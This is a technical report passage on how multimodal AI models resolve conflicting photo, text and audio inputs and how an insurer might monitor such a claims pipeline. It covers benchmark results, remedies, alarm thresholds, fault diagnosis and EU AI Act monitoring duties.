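Perhaps the insurer could ask the model whether the photo and the form agree. *CrossCheck-Bench* (Tian, Si and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 vision-language models on skills that such a check requires. Its nearly 15,000 questions are built from online shopping material, with contradictions inserted into some of it. Level 1 questions test single skills, such as reading the brand on a package. Level 2 questions combine a few skills, such as those needed to decide whether a brand sells the kind of product in the picture. Level 3 questions require a judgment from several clues, such as whether a seller is hiding a logo or using a brand that doesn't make the product.

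| Average of the task scores | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 92.8% | 94.7% | 88.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 77.1% | 85.2% | 69.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 77.0% | 78.9% | 73.1% |
| InternVL3-78B | 69.6% | 79.6% | 67.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 58.7% | 66.4% | 59.3% |

These averages peak at level 2 for both people and models, although Tian and colleagues describe a consistent decline from level 1 to level 3. Level 3 is clearly harder than level 2. On one level 3 task, a yes-or-no question about whether a video hides a product's logo, the models scored between 50% and 66%, compared with 82% for people. The best model, GPT-4.1, averaged 76.8% over all 15 tasks. The human scores listed in the paper average 91.9%, although the paper gives the human average as 95.2%.

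In *Multimodal Inconsistency Reasoning (MMIR)*, Yan, Fan and colleagues (2025) gave six models the more open task of finding one error inserted into each of 534 web pages, slides and posters. OpenAI's o1 found 51.4% of the errors, GPT-4o 33.1%, and four smaller open models 14% to 18%. When the models could choose from descriptions of the elements on the page, GPT-4o's score rose to 47.8%, while o1's hardly changed. GPT-4o apparently had more trouble locating the conflict than recognising it once the elements were described in words. For the insurer, this favours asking about specific pairs, such as the damaged part in the photo and on the form, over asking the model to look for problems in general.

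Both benchmarks used models from 2024 and 2025, and newer models may do better. The later tests that address the question directly also used older or smaller models. *SIGNPOST-Bench* (2026) added misleading text to material about where a photo was taken. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged a conflict in 35.2% of the altered cases, and GPT-4o mini did so in 13.9%.

In *Compositional Failure in Audio-Visual LLMs*, Sudheer, Li and colleagues (2026) asked a 7-billion-parameter model whether sound and video matched, and it performed at about chance. Three ways of aligning the two inputs changed how often it answered yes, but none made it better at telling matches from mismatches. A rise in reported conflicts may therefore mean only that the model has become more likely to report a conflict, whether or not one exists. The insurer can check this with a labelled set of matching and conflicting claims.

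### Noticing a conflict unprompted

Piao and colleagues tested five models on 8,000 samples with conflicting inputs, using neutral, open questions that didn't mention the conflict, as in ordinary use. They counted an answer as unbiased if it acknowledged the conflict, listed all three inputs without choosing, or declined to answer. Such answers were most common when all three inputs were written or spoken sentences, but even then they made up only 1.5% to 13.6% of the answers for four of the five models.

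Qwen2.5-Omni was the exception at 60.1%, but most of its unbiased answers included a refusal or a request for clarification. About 76% of its unbiased answers acknowledged the disagreement. That is roughly 45% of all its answers under this condition, compared with about 7% for Gemini 3 Flash. An insurer that relied on the model to flag conflicts would miss most of them.

### Which input wins

Deng and colleagues added false descriptions to questions about photos and found that the older vision-language models they tested often followed the text, even when warned that it might contain errors. With the warning, the text preference ratio ranged from 10% for Claude Sonnet to 86% for LLaVA-NeXT-7B. The ratio also depended heavily on the task. GPT-4o's was 27% on general photos, 49% on mathematical figures, and under 1% when it had to identify a website's brand from a screenshot and HTML code containing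 a false name. A ratio from a published benchmark is therefore a poor guide to how a model will treat insurance forms.

Newer models that also accept sound tend to favour the image. Yan, Cao and colleagues (2026) gave ten of them 1,000 sets of conflicting image, sound and text in *Beyond Text-Dominance*, and made them choose one of three answers. Eight models chose the image more than half the time, led by Gemini 3 Flash at 82%. The other two slightly favoured the text. No model chose the sound in more than 21% of cases. Piao and colleagues also found that the image won most often in 18 of 20 combinations of model and condition.

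*C³PO* (Mukherjee, Negi and colleagues, 2026) uses questions that have a correct answer even though the inputs conflict. People answered 88.6% of all the benchmark's questions correctly, and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 73.2% correctly. Gemini may have had an advantage because another Gemini model helped write the questions. Across ten models, 86% to 95% of the failures came from following one input and ignoring the rest.

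Some conflicts were far harder than others. When a video showed what had caused an event and a voice confidently named another cause, the models averaged 5.5%. They averaged 61.6% when a voice added a disclaimer, such as a warning that a ruler in the picture was only illustrative, and a separate image was available. Mukherjee and colleagues credit both the disclaimer and the extra image, which could act as a tie-breaker, but the comparison can't separate the two effects.

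### Remedies that researchers have measured

Asking a model to reason step by step has helped little, and other remedies have had larger effects. On MMIR, it changed the four open models' scores by between −1.8 and +2.2 points. In *CrossCheck-Bench*, it raised accuracy on rule-based logic from 49.1% to 50.8% but lowered accuracy on reading text in a marked region from 58.7% to 56.3%.

| Remedy | Improvement | Cost or side effect |
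|---|---|---|
| Instruction to focus on the image (LLaVA-NeXT-7B) | Accuracy with false text rose from 28.7% to 34.3% | Accuracy with irrelevant text fell by about 1 point |
| Further training on 1,000 examples (LLaVA-NeXT-7B) | Accuracy with false text rose from 28.7% to 71.3% | Accuracy with correct text fell from 92.3% to 87.6% |
| Second pass with the relevant parts of the image marked (*CrossCheck-Bench*) | Accuracy on numbers rose from 61.2% to 65.3%, on logic from 49.1% to 53.5% | A second model call |
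| Contrastive decoding (Gemma 4) | Unbiased answers rose from 7.2% to 38.6% | Extra computation for each word, more answers that follow the text |

Deng and colleagues included correct, false and irrelevant texts in their training examples, as well as text-only questions. Without the text-only questions, the model could learn to reject all text.

Contrastive decoding, which Piao and colleagues tested, calculates each next word twice, once from all the inputs and once from the sound and the question only. It then combines the two sets of scores:

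z = (1 + α) · z_sound − α · z_all

With α = 0.5, this weakens words the model favours mainly because of the image. The figures in the table are for written and spoken sentences, and the improvement was smaller with real photos and recordings. The model still rarely gave answers that followed the sound, so the method made it more cautious but no better at using the audio.

Training can shift the balance towards sound. In 67 of the 260 conflicts in *Seeing What Should Be Heard* (2026), the original model followed the image while both retrained versions followed the sound. Any of these remedies deliberately changes how much each input contributes, so the insurer has to measure a new baseline.

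### Deciding which input should win

Favouring one input is often correct. Piao and colleagues made all three inputs equally reliable so that a model had no reason to prefer any of them, but real inputs are rarely equal. Suppose the photo alone gives the right answer to "total loss or not" in 98% of claims and the form alone in 95%, with independent errors. They then disagree on 6.8% of claims, and the photo is right in 72% of these. A model that always follows the photo is using the better source, but out of 10,000 claims it will still decide 190 of the 680 conflicts wrongly, so the insurer may prefer to have people review all 680.

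Models take some account of reliability. Deng and colleagues found that they tended to follow whichever input gave the more certain answer on its own. *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested models with prompts that stated a false number of objects in a picture, and the models corrected the number less often when there were more objects. Relying on the text is reasonable when counting is difficult, but here it led models to repeat a false number. The answer alone doesn't show whether a model counted the objects or copied the number from the prompt.

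Reliability also depends on the question. A photo is good evidence of a dent and poor evidence of when the accident happened. A monitor therefore needs an expected resolution for each kind of conflict:

| Conflict | Expected resolution |
|---|---|
| The photo shows a scratch, the form reports a total loss | Refer to a person |
| The photo shows a dented bumper, the form also lists a broken sensor behind it | Follow the form, up to a set sum |
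| The photo shows the left door, the form names the right door | Ask the customer |
| The photo is older than the accident date on the form | Refer to a person as possible fraud |

The insurer can then record, for each row of the table, how often the model does what that row requires. A single text preference ratio would be misleading because it would rise if more customers claimed for hidden sensors, even though following the form is correct in those cases.

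Some conflicts may occur too rarely to measure, but staff can create them. They could take 50 genuine total-loss claims and replace each photo with one of a similar car that has only a scratch. The model should refer all 50 to a person. If it approves 12 for payment, the insurer learns the same day that the form overrode the photo in 24% of the test claims.

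## Setting thresholds and acting on alarms from several levels

An insurer that monitors its components, decisions, intermediate data and disagreement rates could easily have 40 monitors. Suppose each one raises a false alarm on 1% of normal days. If the monitors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm on a given day is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or about 33%. The expected number of false alarms is 0.4 a day, or about 12 a month. If one real fault also occurs each month and raises one alarm, only one alarm in 13 is justified.

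Monitors that use the same data aren't independent, so their false alarms bunch together on fewer days, though the average number stays the same. In the extreme case, all 40 monitors would go off together on 1% of days and none would on the other days. Staff would be interrupted less often, but 40 simultaneous alarms look like a serious failure.

### Fewer false alarms, slower detection

A false-alarm budget is based on how many false alarms staff have time to investigate. If the insurer accepts one a month, each of the 40 monitors can raise one every 1,200 days. The insurer can also divide the budget unequally, allowing more false alarms from monitors that look for expensive faults.

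A persistence rule raises an alarm only if a monitor passes its limit several times in a row, for example on two consecutive days. The table compares this rule with one-day limits, assuming that a monitor's daily values are independent and normally distributed. A small fault shifts the average by 2 standard deviations and a large one by 5.

| Rule for each of the 40 monitors | False alarms in total | Average days to find a small fault | Average days to find a large fault |
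|---|---|---|---|
| Limit that 1% of normal days exceed | 12 a month | 2.7 | 1.0 |
| Limit that 1 in 1,200 normal days exceeds | 1 a month | 7.9 | 1.0 |
| Limit that 1 in 10,000 normal days exceeds | 1 in 250 days | 23 | 1.1 |
| The 1% limit, passed two days in a row | 1 in 250 days | 9.9 | 2.0 |

The last two rules produce equally few false alarms, but the persistence rule finds the small fault in less than half the time. It finds the large fault more slowly because it always needs a second day. The insurer could use it for a slow decline in reading accuracy and keep a one-day limit for sums that are suddenly a hundred times too high. Persistence helps less when normal disturbances last several days, such as over a holiday, because two bad days in a row are much more common.

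The Bonferroni correction is another way to budget false alarms. If 40 monitors share a 5% daily chance of any false alarm equally, each gets 0.125%, and together they raise about one false alarm every 20 days. In 1995, Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg proposed a less strict correction. It uses each monitor's p-value, the probability of a result at least that extreme if nothing is wrong. The procedure ranks the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th value is at most (k/m) × 5%, and reports the k monitors with the smallest p-values. A single disturbed monitor still needs a p-value of at most 0.125%, but five disturbed monitors can each have a p-value as high as 0.625%. The 1995 correction therefore delays detection less than Bonferroni when one fault affects several monitors.

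A team can also wait for different signals to agree before acting. One focus group in the study by Leest and colleagues acted on a shift only when several measurements changed together, such as the share of empty values in an input and the distribution of predictions. A participant said this gave "a much cleaner signal". But a team that always waits for the output to change will miss every masked fault.

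### Setting a limit from data and costs

To choose a limit for the text reader, the insurer needs to know how often each possible limit would raise a false alarm or miss a fault, and what each mistake costs. It can estimate the error rates from validation data, such as records of normal weeks and old forms with inserted faults.

Suppose a clerk checks 200 forms a week. The text reader normally misreads 5% of them, and a fault raises this to 10%. Such a fault is present in 2% of weeks, and investigating a false alarm costs €500. The expected weekly cost of mistakes is then

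0.98 × false-alarm rate × €500 + 0.02 × miss rate × cost of a missed week

A missed week costs €2,000 if the fusion step repairs most of the errors and €50,000 if it repairs none.

| Alarm at | False-alarm rate | Miss rate | Weekly cost, most errors repaired | Weekly cost, no errors repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 errors | 13.0% | 5.7% | €66 | **€120** |
| 16 errors | 4.4% | 14.3% | €27 | €165 |
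| 18 errors | 1.2% | 28.5% | **€17** | €291 |
| 20 errors | 0.3% | 46.6% | €20 | €467 |

The same text reader with the same fault needs a limit of 14 errors in one pipeline and 18 in the other. A supplier's default limit can't suit both pipelines, because the harm from a missed fault depends on what happens downstream.

For the final output, the insurer can base the threshold on the cost of wrong decisions. If it decides 1,000 claims a week and a wrong decision costs €300 on average, each percentage point of extra errors costs €3,000 a week. The insurer can decide how much extra cost it will accept and use a sequential test to check whether the error rate has exceeded the corresponding level.

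A shift in intermediate data can't be priced this way, so its limit has to be based mainly on normal variation. The insurer could compare each of 52 normal weeks with the baseline and use the largest distance as the limit. A new normal week then has a 1 in 53 chance of exceeding it, if it resembles the others. With 40 such monitors, the insurer would still get about three false alarms a month. A year of data is also too little to set a limit that gives one false alarm in 1,200 weeks. Knowledge of the subject can help. One team in the focus groups knew that about 5% of its predictions should be positive, so a jump to 20% would mean that either the population or the model had changed.

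Monitoring needs one limit for disagreement on a single claim and another for the overall disagreement rate. If one conflict in seven is a real error and a manual check costs €30, holding back a payment is worthwhile when the possible overpayment exceeds 7 × €30, or €210. The overall rate needs a lower limit as well as an upper one, because shared errors can make it fall.

### How tight should component limits be?

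The main argument for tight component limits is that a masked fault leaves the pipeline vulnerable to a second one. In the example above, a 10% chance that the fusion step's repairs also fail during a missed week would raise that week's expected cost from €2,000 to €6,800, but would move the best limit only from 18 errors to 17. The best limit would drop to 14 only if the repairs failed in more than two thirds of such weeks.

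Critics of tight limits reply that staff will spend their time on harmless faults. Naveed and colleagues support this, concluding that adding monitors or making them more sensitive often increases manual investigation without improving the response. These numbers also support the critics if every alarm leads to a full investigation.

A cheaper first response to an alarm makes a tighter limit worthwhile. Suppose the clerk first checks another 200 forms, which costs €100 and is enough to dismiss a false alarm. The best limit then drops from 18 errors to 16, even when the fusion step repairs most errors. The insurer can save the full investigation for faults that the second sample confirms.

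### Reading several alarms together

In four of the seven focus groups, practitioners said they needed signals from both ends of the system. Practitioners need downstream measurements to tell whether an upstream fault matters, and upstream measurements to find the cause of a downstream alarm. The insurer can use the two together to choose its next test.

| Alarms | Likely explanation | Next test | Alternative explanation |
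|---|---|---|---|
| Text reader less accurate, decisions stable | The fusion step masks the errors | Compare the misread sums with the sums the fusion step used | The errors are in fields that don't affect the decision |
| More wrong decisions, components quiet | A boundary failure, a changed goal or a missing check | Trace 20 wrong decisions back through the stored data, comparing units, formats and versions | Outside conditions, such as prices, have changed the correct answers |
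| Damage scores shifted, nothing else | New kinds of claims or a changed image model | Label a sample of claims | A harmless seasonal change |
| Disagreement rate up, nothing else | The image model or text reader makes more errors | Check 50 conflicts by hand | More claims for hidden parts, or an outdated table of repair bills |
| Disagreement rate down, nothing else | The image model and text reader share more errors | Check 50 claims on which they agree | A real improvement |
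| Text reader, form fields and decisions all abnormal | One fault is spreading from the text reader | Correct the fields and rerun the claims | A common cause, such as blurred uploads, also affects the photos |
| More complaints, all monitors quiet | A fault in a small group | Calculate error rates by group | Customers can find the complaint form more easily |

In the first combination, the fusion step may correct most of the misread sums but still leave some customers with wrong decisions. If all the errors are in phone numbers, they don't affect the payments.

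Delayed outcome data can produce the same pattern. A text reader's accuracy may drop on Monday, but the garage bills that would show wrong payments arrive weeks later. Until then, every fault in the text reader looks masked. Staff should therefore compare measurements for claims from the same week, rather than alarms that arrive on the same day, or audit some of the new decisions immediately.

In the second combination, every component may be working as its developers intended. Suppose the insurer decides that claims under €1,000 no longer need a person's approval, but nobody updates the fusion step. Auditors who apply the new policy will then count its referrals of those claims as errors. Two focus groups reported a related disagreement about what counts as correct. Data scientists were satisfied if a model's predictions matched the true rate in the population, while business staff wanted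 the system to take action at a certain rate.

When only the intermediate data have shifted, a labelled sample can put an upper bound on the likely harm. If staff find no errors in 100 randomly chosen claims, the error rate is probably below 3%, because a rate of 3% or more would produce no errors in the sample less than 5% of the time. The sample should come from claims that arrived after the shift, and a new type of car may need its own sample.

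### One sensor fault, one alarm

A single upstream fault can set off alarms in every component that depends on it. *Modular Fault Diagnosis Framework for Complex Autonomous Driving Systems*, by Orf, Ochs and colleagues (2024), describes a way to prevent this. They built it for automated shuttle buses that carry the public in Germany, where the law requires a safety driver on board. These drivers aren't technical experts, so the display has to be easy to understand.

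The system sorts its checks into eight groups, including sensors, localization (working out where the shuttle is), perception and planning. A group shows an error if any of its checks does. This rule catches faults easily, but false alarms from the individual checks add up. If a group had ten independent checks, each with a 1% false-alarm rate, it would show a false error about 10% of the time.

A dependency graph records which groups need data from which others. When one group shows an error, the system marks the groups that depend on it as "ignore" and greys them out on the display. The system also considers the vehicle's state, so a missing route plan counts as an error while the shuttle is driving but not while it waits at a stop.

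Orf and colleagues demonstrated this in six scenarios:

1. They caused a sensor failure with the dependency graph switched off, and the alarms spread to localization and perception.
2. They repeated the failure with the graph on. Only the sensor group stayed in error, after a brief error in localization.
3. They caused a localization failure. Localization showed an error, the system ignored perception, and the sensor group stayed normal.
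4. They stopped the planner's messages while the shuttle was waiting, and the system ignored the planning group.
5. The shuttle became active, and the system stopped ignoring the planning group.
6. The planner failed while the shuttle was active, and the planning group showed an error at once.

In the second scenario, sensor messages stopped, but a localization check raised the first alarm. The sensor check reacted later because it counts messages over a sliding window. Anyone who blamed the component with the earliest alarm would have inspected localization instead of the sensors. Smoothing causes this delay, much as a persistence rule adds an extra day.

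The scenarios show that the logic works for faults the researchers caused themselves, but the paper doesn't report how often the system misses real faults or raises false alarms. No scenario had two independent faults at once, such as a localization fault during a sensor failure. In that case, the "ignore" label could hide the localization fault. The graph also took a lot of expert knowledge to build, and a missing dependency would let duplicate alarms through.

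The insurer could adapt the idea with one change. When the text reader fails, the program can silence the fusion step's alarms about live claims, since those alarms probably have the same cause. But it should leave the fusion step's test on clean reference claims active, because a failure on that test points to a second fault.

### Current practice

Few teams have the measurements that such a system needs. In six of the seven focus groups, practitioners relied mainly on the distribution of model predictions as a general warning sign, although almost anything upstream can change it. Faulty data was the most common failure. One team took several months to notice that a filter had removed a quarter of its data. Data engineers usually checked the tables and machine-learning engineers checked the model, which left gaps where their work met. One participant said their team relied on colleagues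 for monitoring.

The review by Naveed and colleagues, from November 2026, found similar problems. The most common complaint, in 31 sources, was difficulty locating the faulty component, followed by unclear responsibilities and missing skills, in 30. Fifteen sources described problems with thresholds and the quality of alarms. Nineteen offered some help, mostly statistical tests and limits that adapt to the data. But the review lists two basic tasks as unsolved: balancing sensitivity against false alarms in a principled way, and merging alarms from the same failure.

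Rao and colleagues reviewed 87 papers and held three workshops for NIST AI 800-4 (March 2026), a report from the US standards institute. About 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies took part in the workshops. Participants said they lacked trusted guidelines for monitoring methods, agreed baselines, and thresholds for deciding when a deviation requires action. Some were unsure what to do after finding an anomaly. The report describes these problems but doesn't test solutions.

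It also lists fragmented logs as an obstacle when components run in different places. Fragmented logs would make the table of alarm combinations hard to use, because staff can't easily tell whether three alarms concern the same claims if the image model logs a photo number, the text reader logs a scan number and the fusion step logs a claim number. The insurer can solve much of this by passing one claim number through every component, though an outside supplier has to agree to record it.

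### Article 72 of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to monitor them after sale, but doesn't require them to monitor each component. Under Article 72, a provider must collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, in proportion to the risks, and check whether the system still meets the Act's requirements. Where relevant, the provider must also analyse how the system interacts with other AI systems. The definition of post-market monitoring, in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), likewise refers to experience with "AI systems", not their parts. A plan that measures only the whole pipeline could therefore comply, if that is enough to show that the pipeline meets the requirements.

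The European Union amended the Act in July 2026. The provider must still write a monitoring plan as part of its technical documentation, but the European Commission can no longer impose a binding template for it. The Commission must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027.

When Article 72 applies is less clear. The amendment postpones the rules on which systems count as high-risk and what their providers must do. These rules now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. Article 72 is in a different chapter, which still applies from the general date of 2 August 2026. Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, lists the monitoring duty as in force since that date for some Annex I products. But a provider can hardly check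 compliance with requirements that don't apply yet, so the duty probably has little practical effect before the later dates.

The claims pipeline would probably not be high-risk, because the Act's list mentions insurance only for risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance. For high-risk systems, Article 25, as amended in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires a provider and the suppliers of its components to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply with the Act. A provider could use this agreement to obtain version numbers and error logs for a text reader it buys, which could help it monitor that component. Suppliers of free, open-source components are exempt unless the component is a general-purpose AI model.
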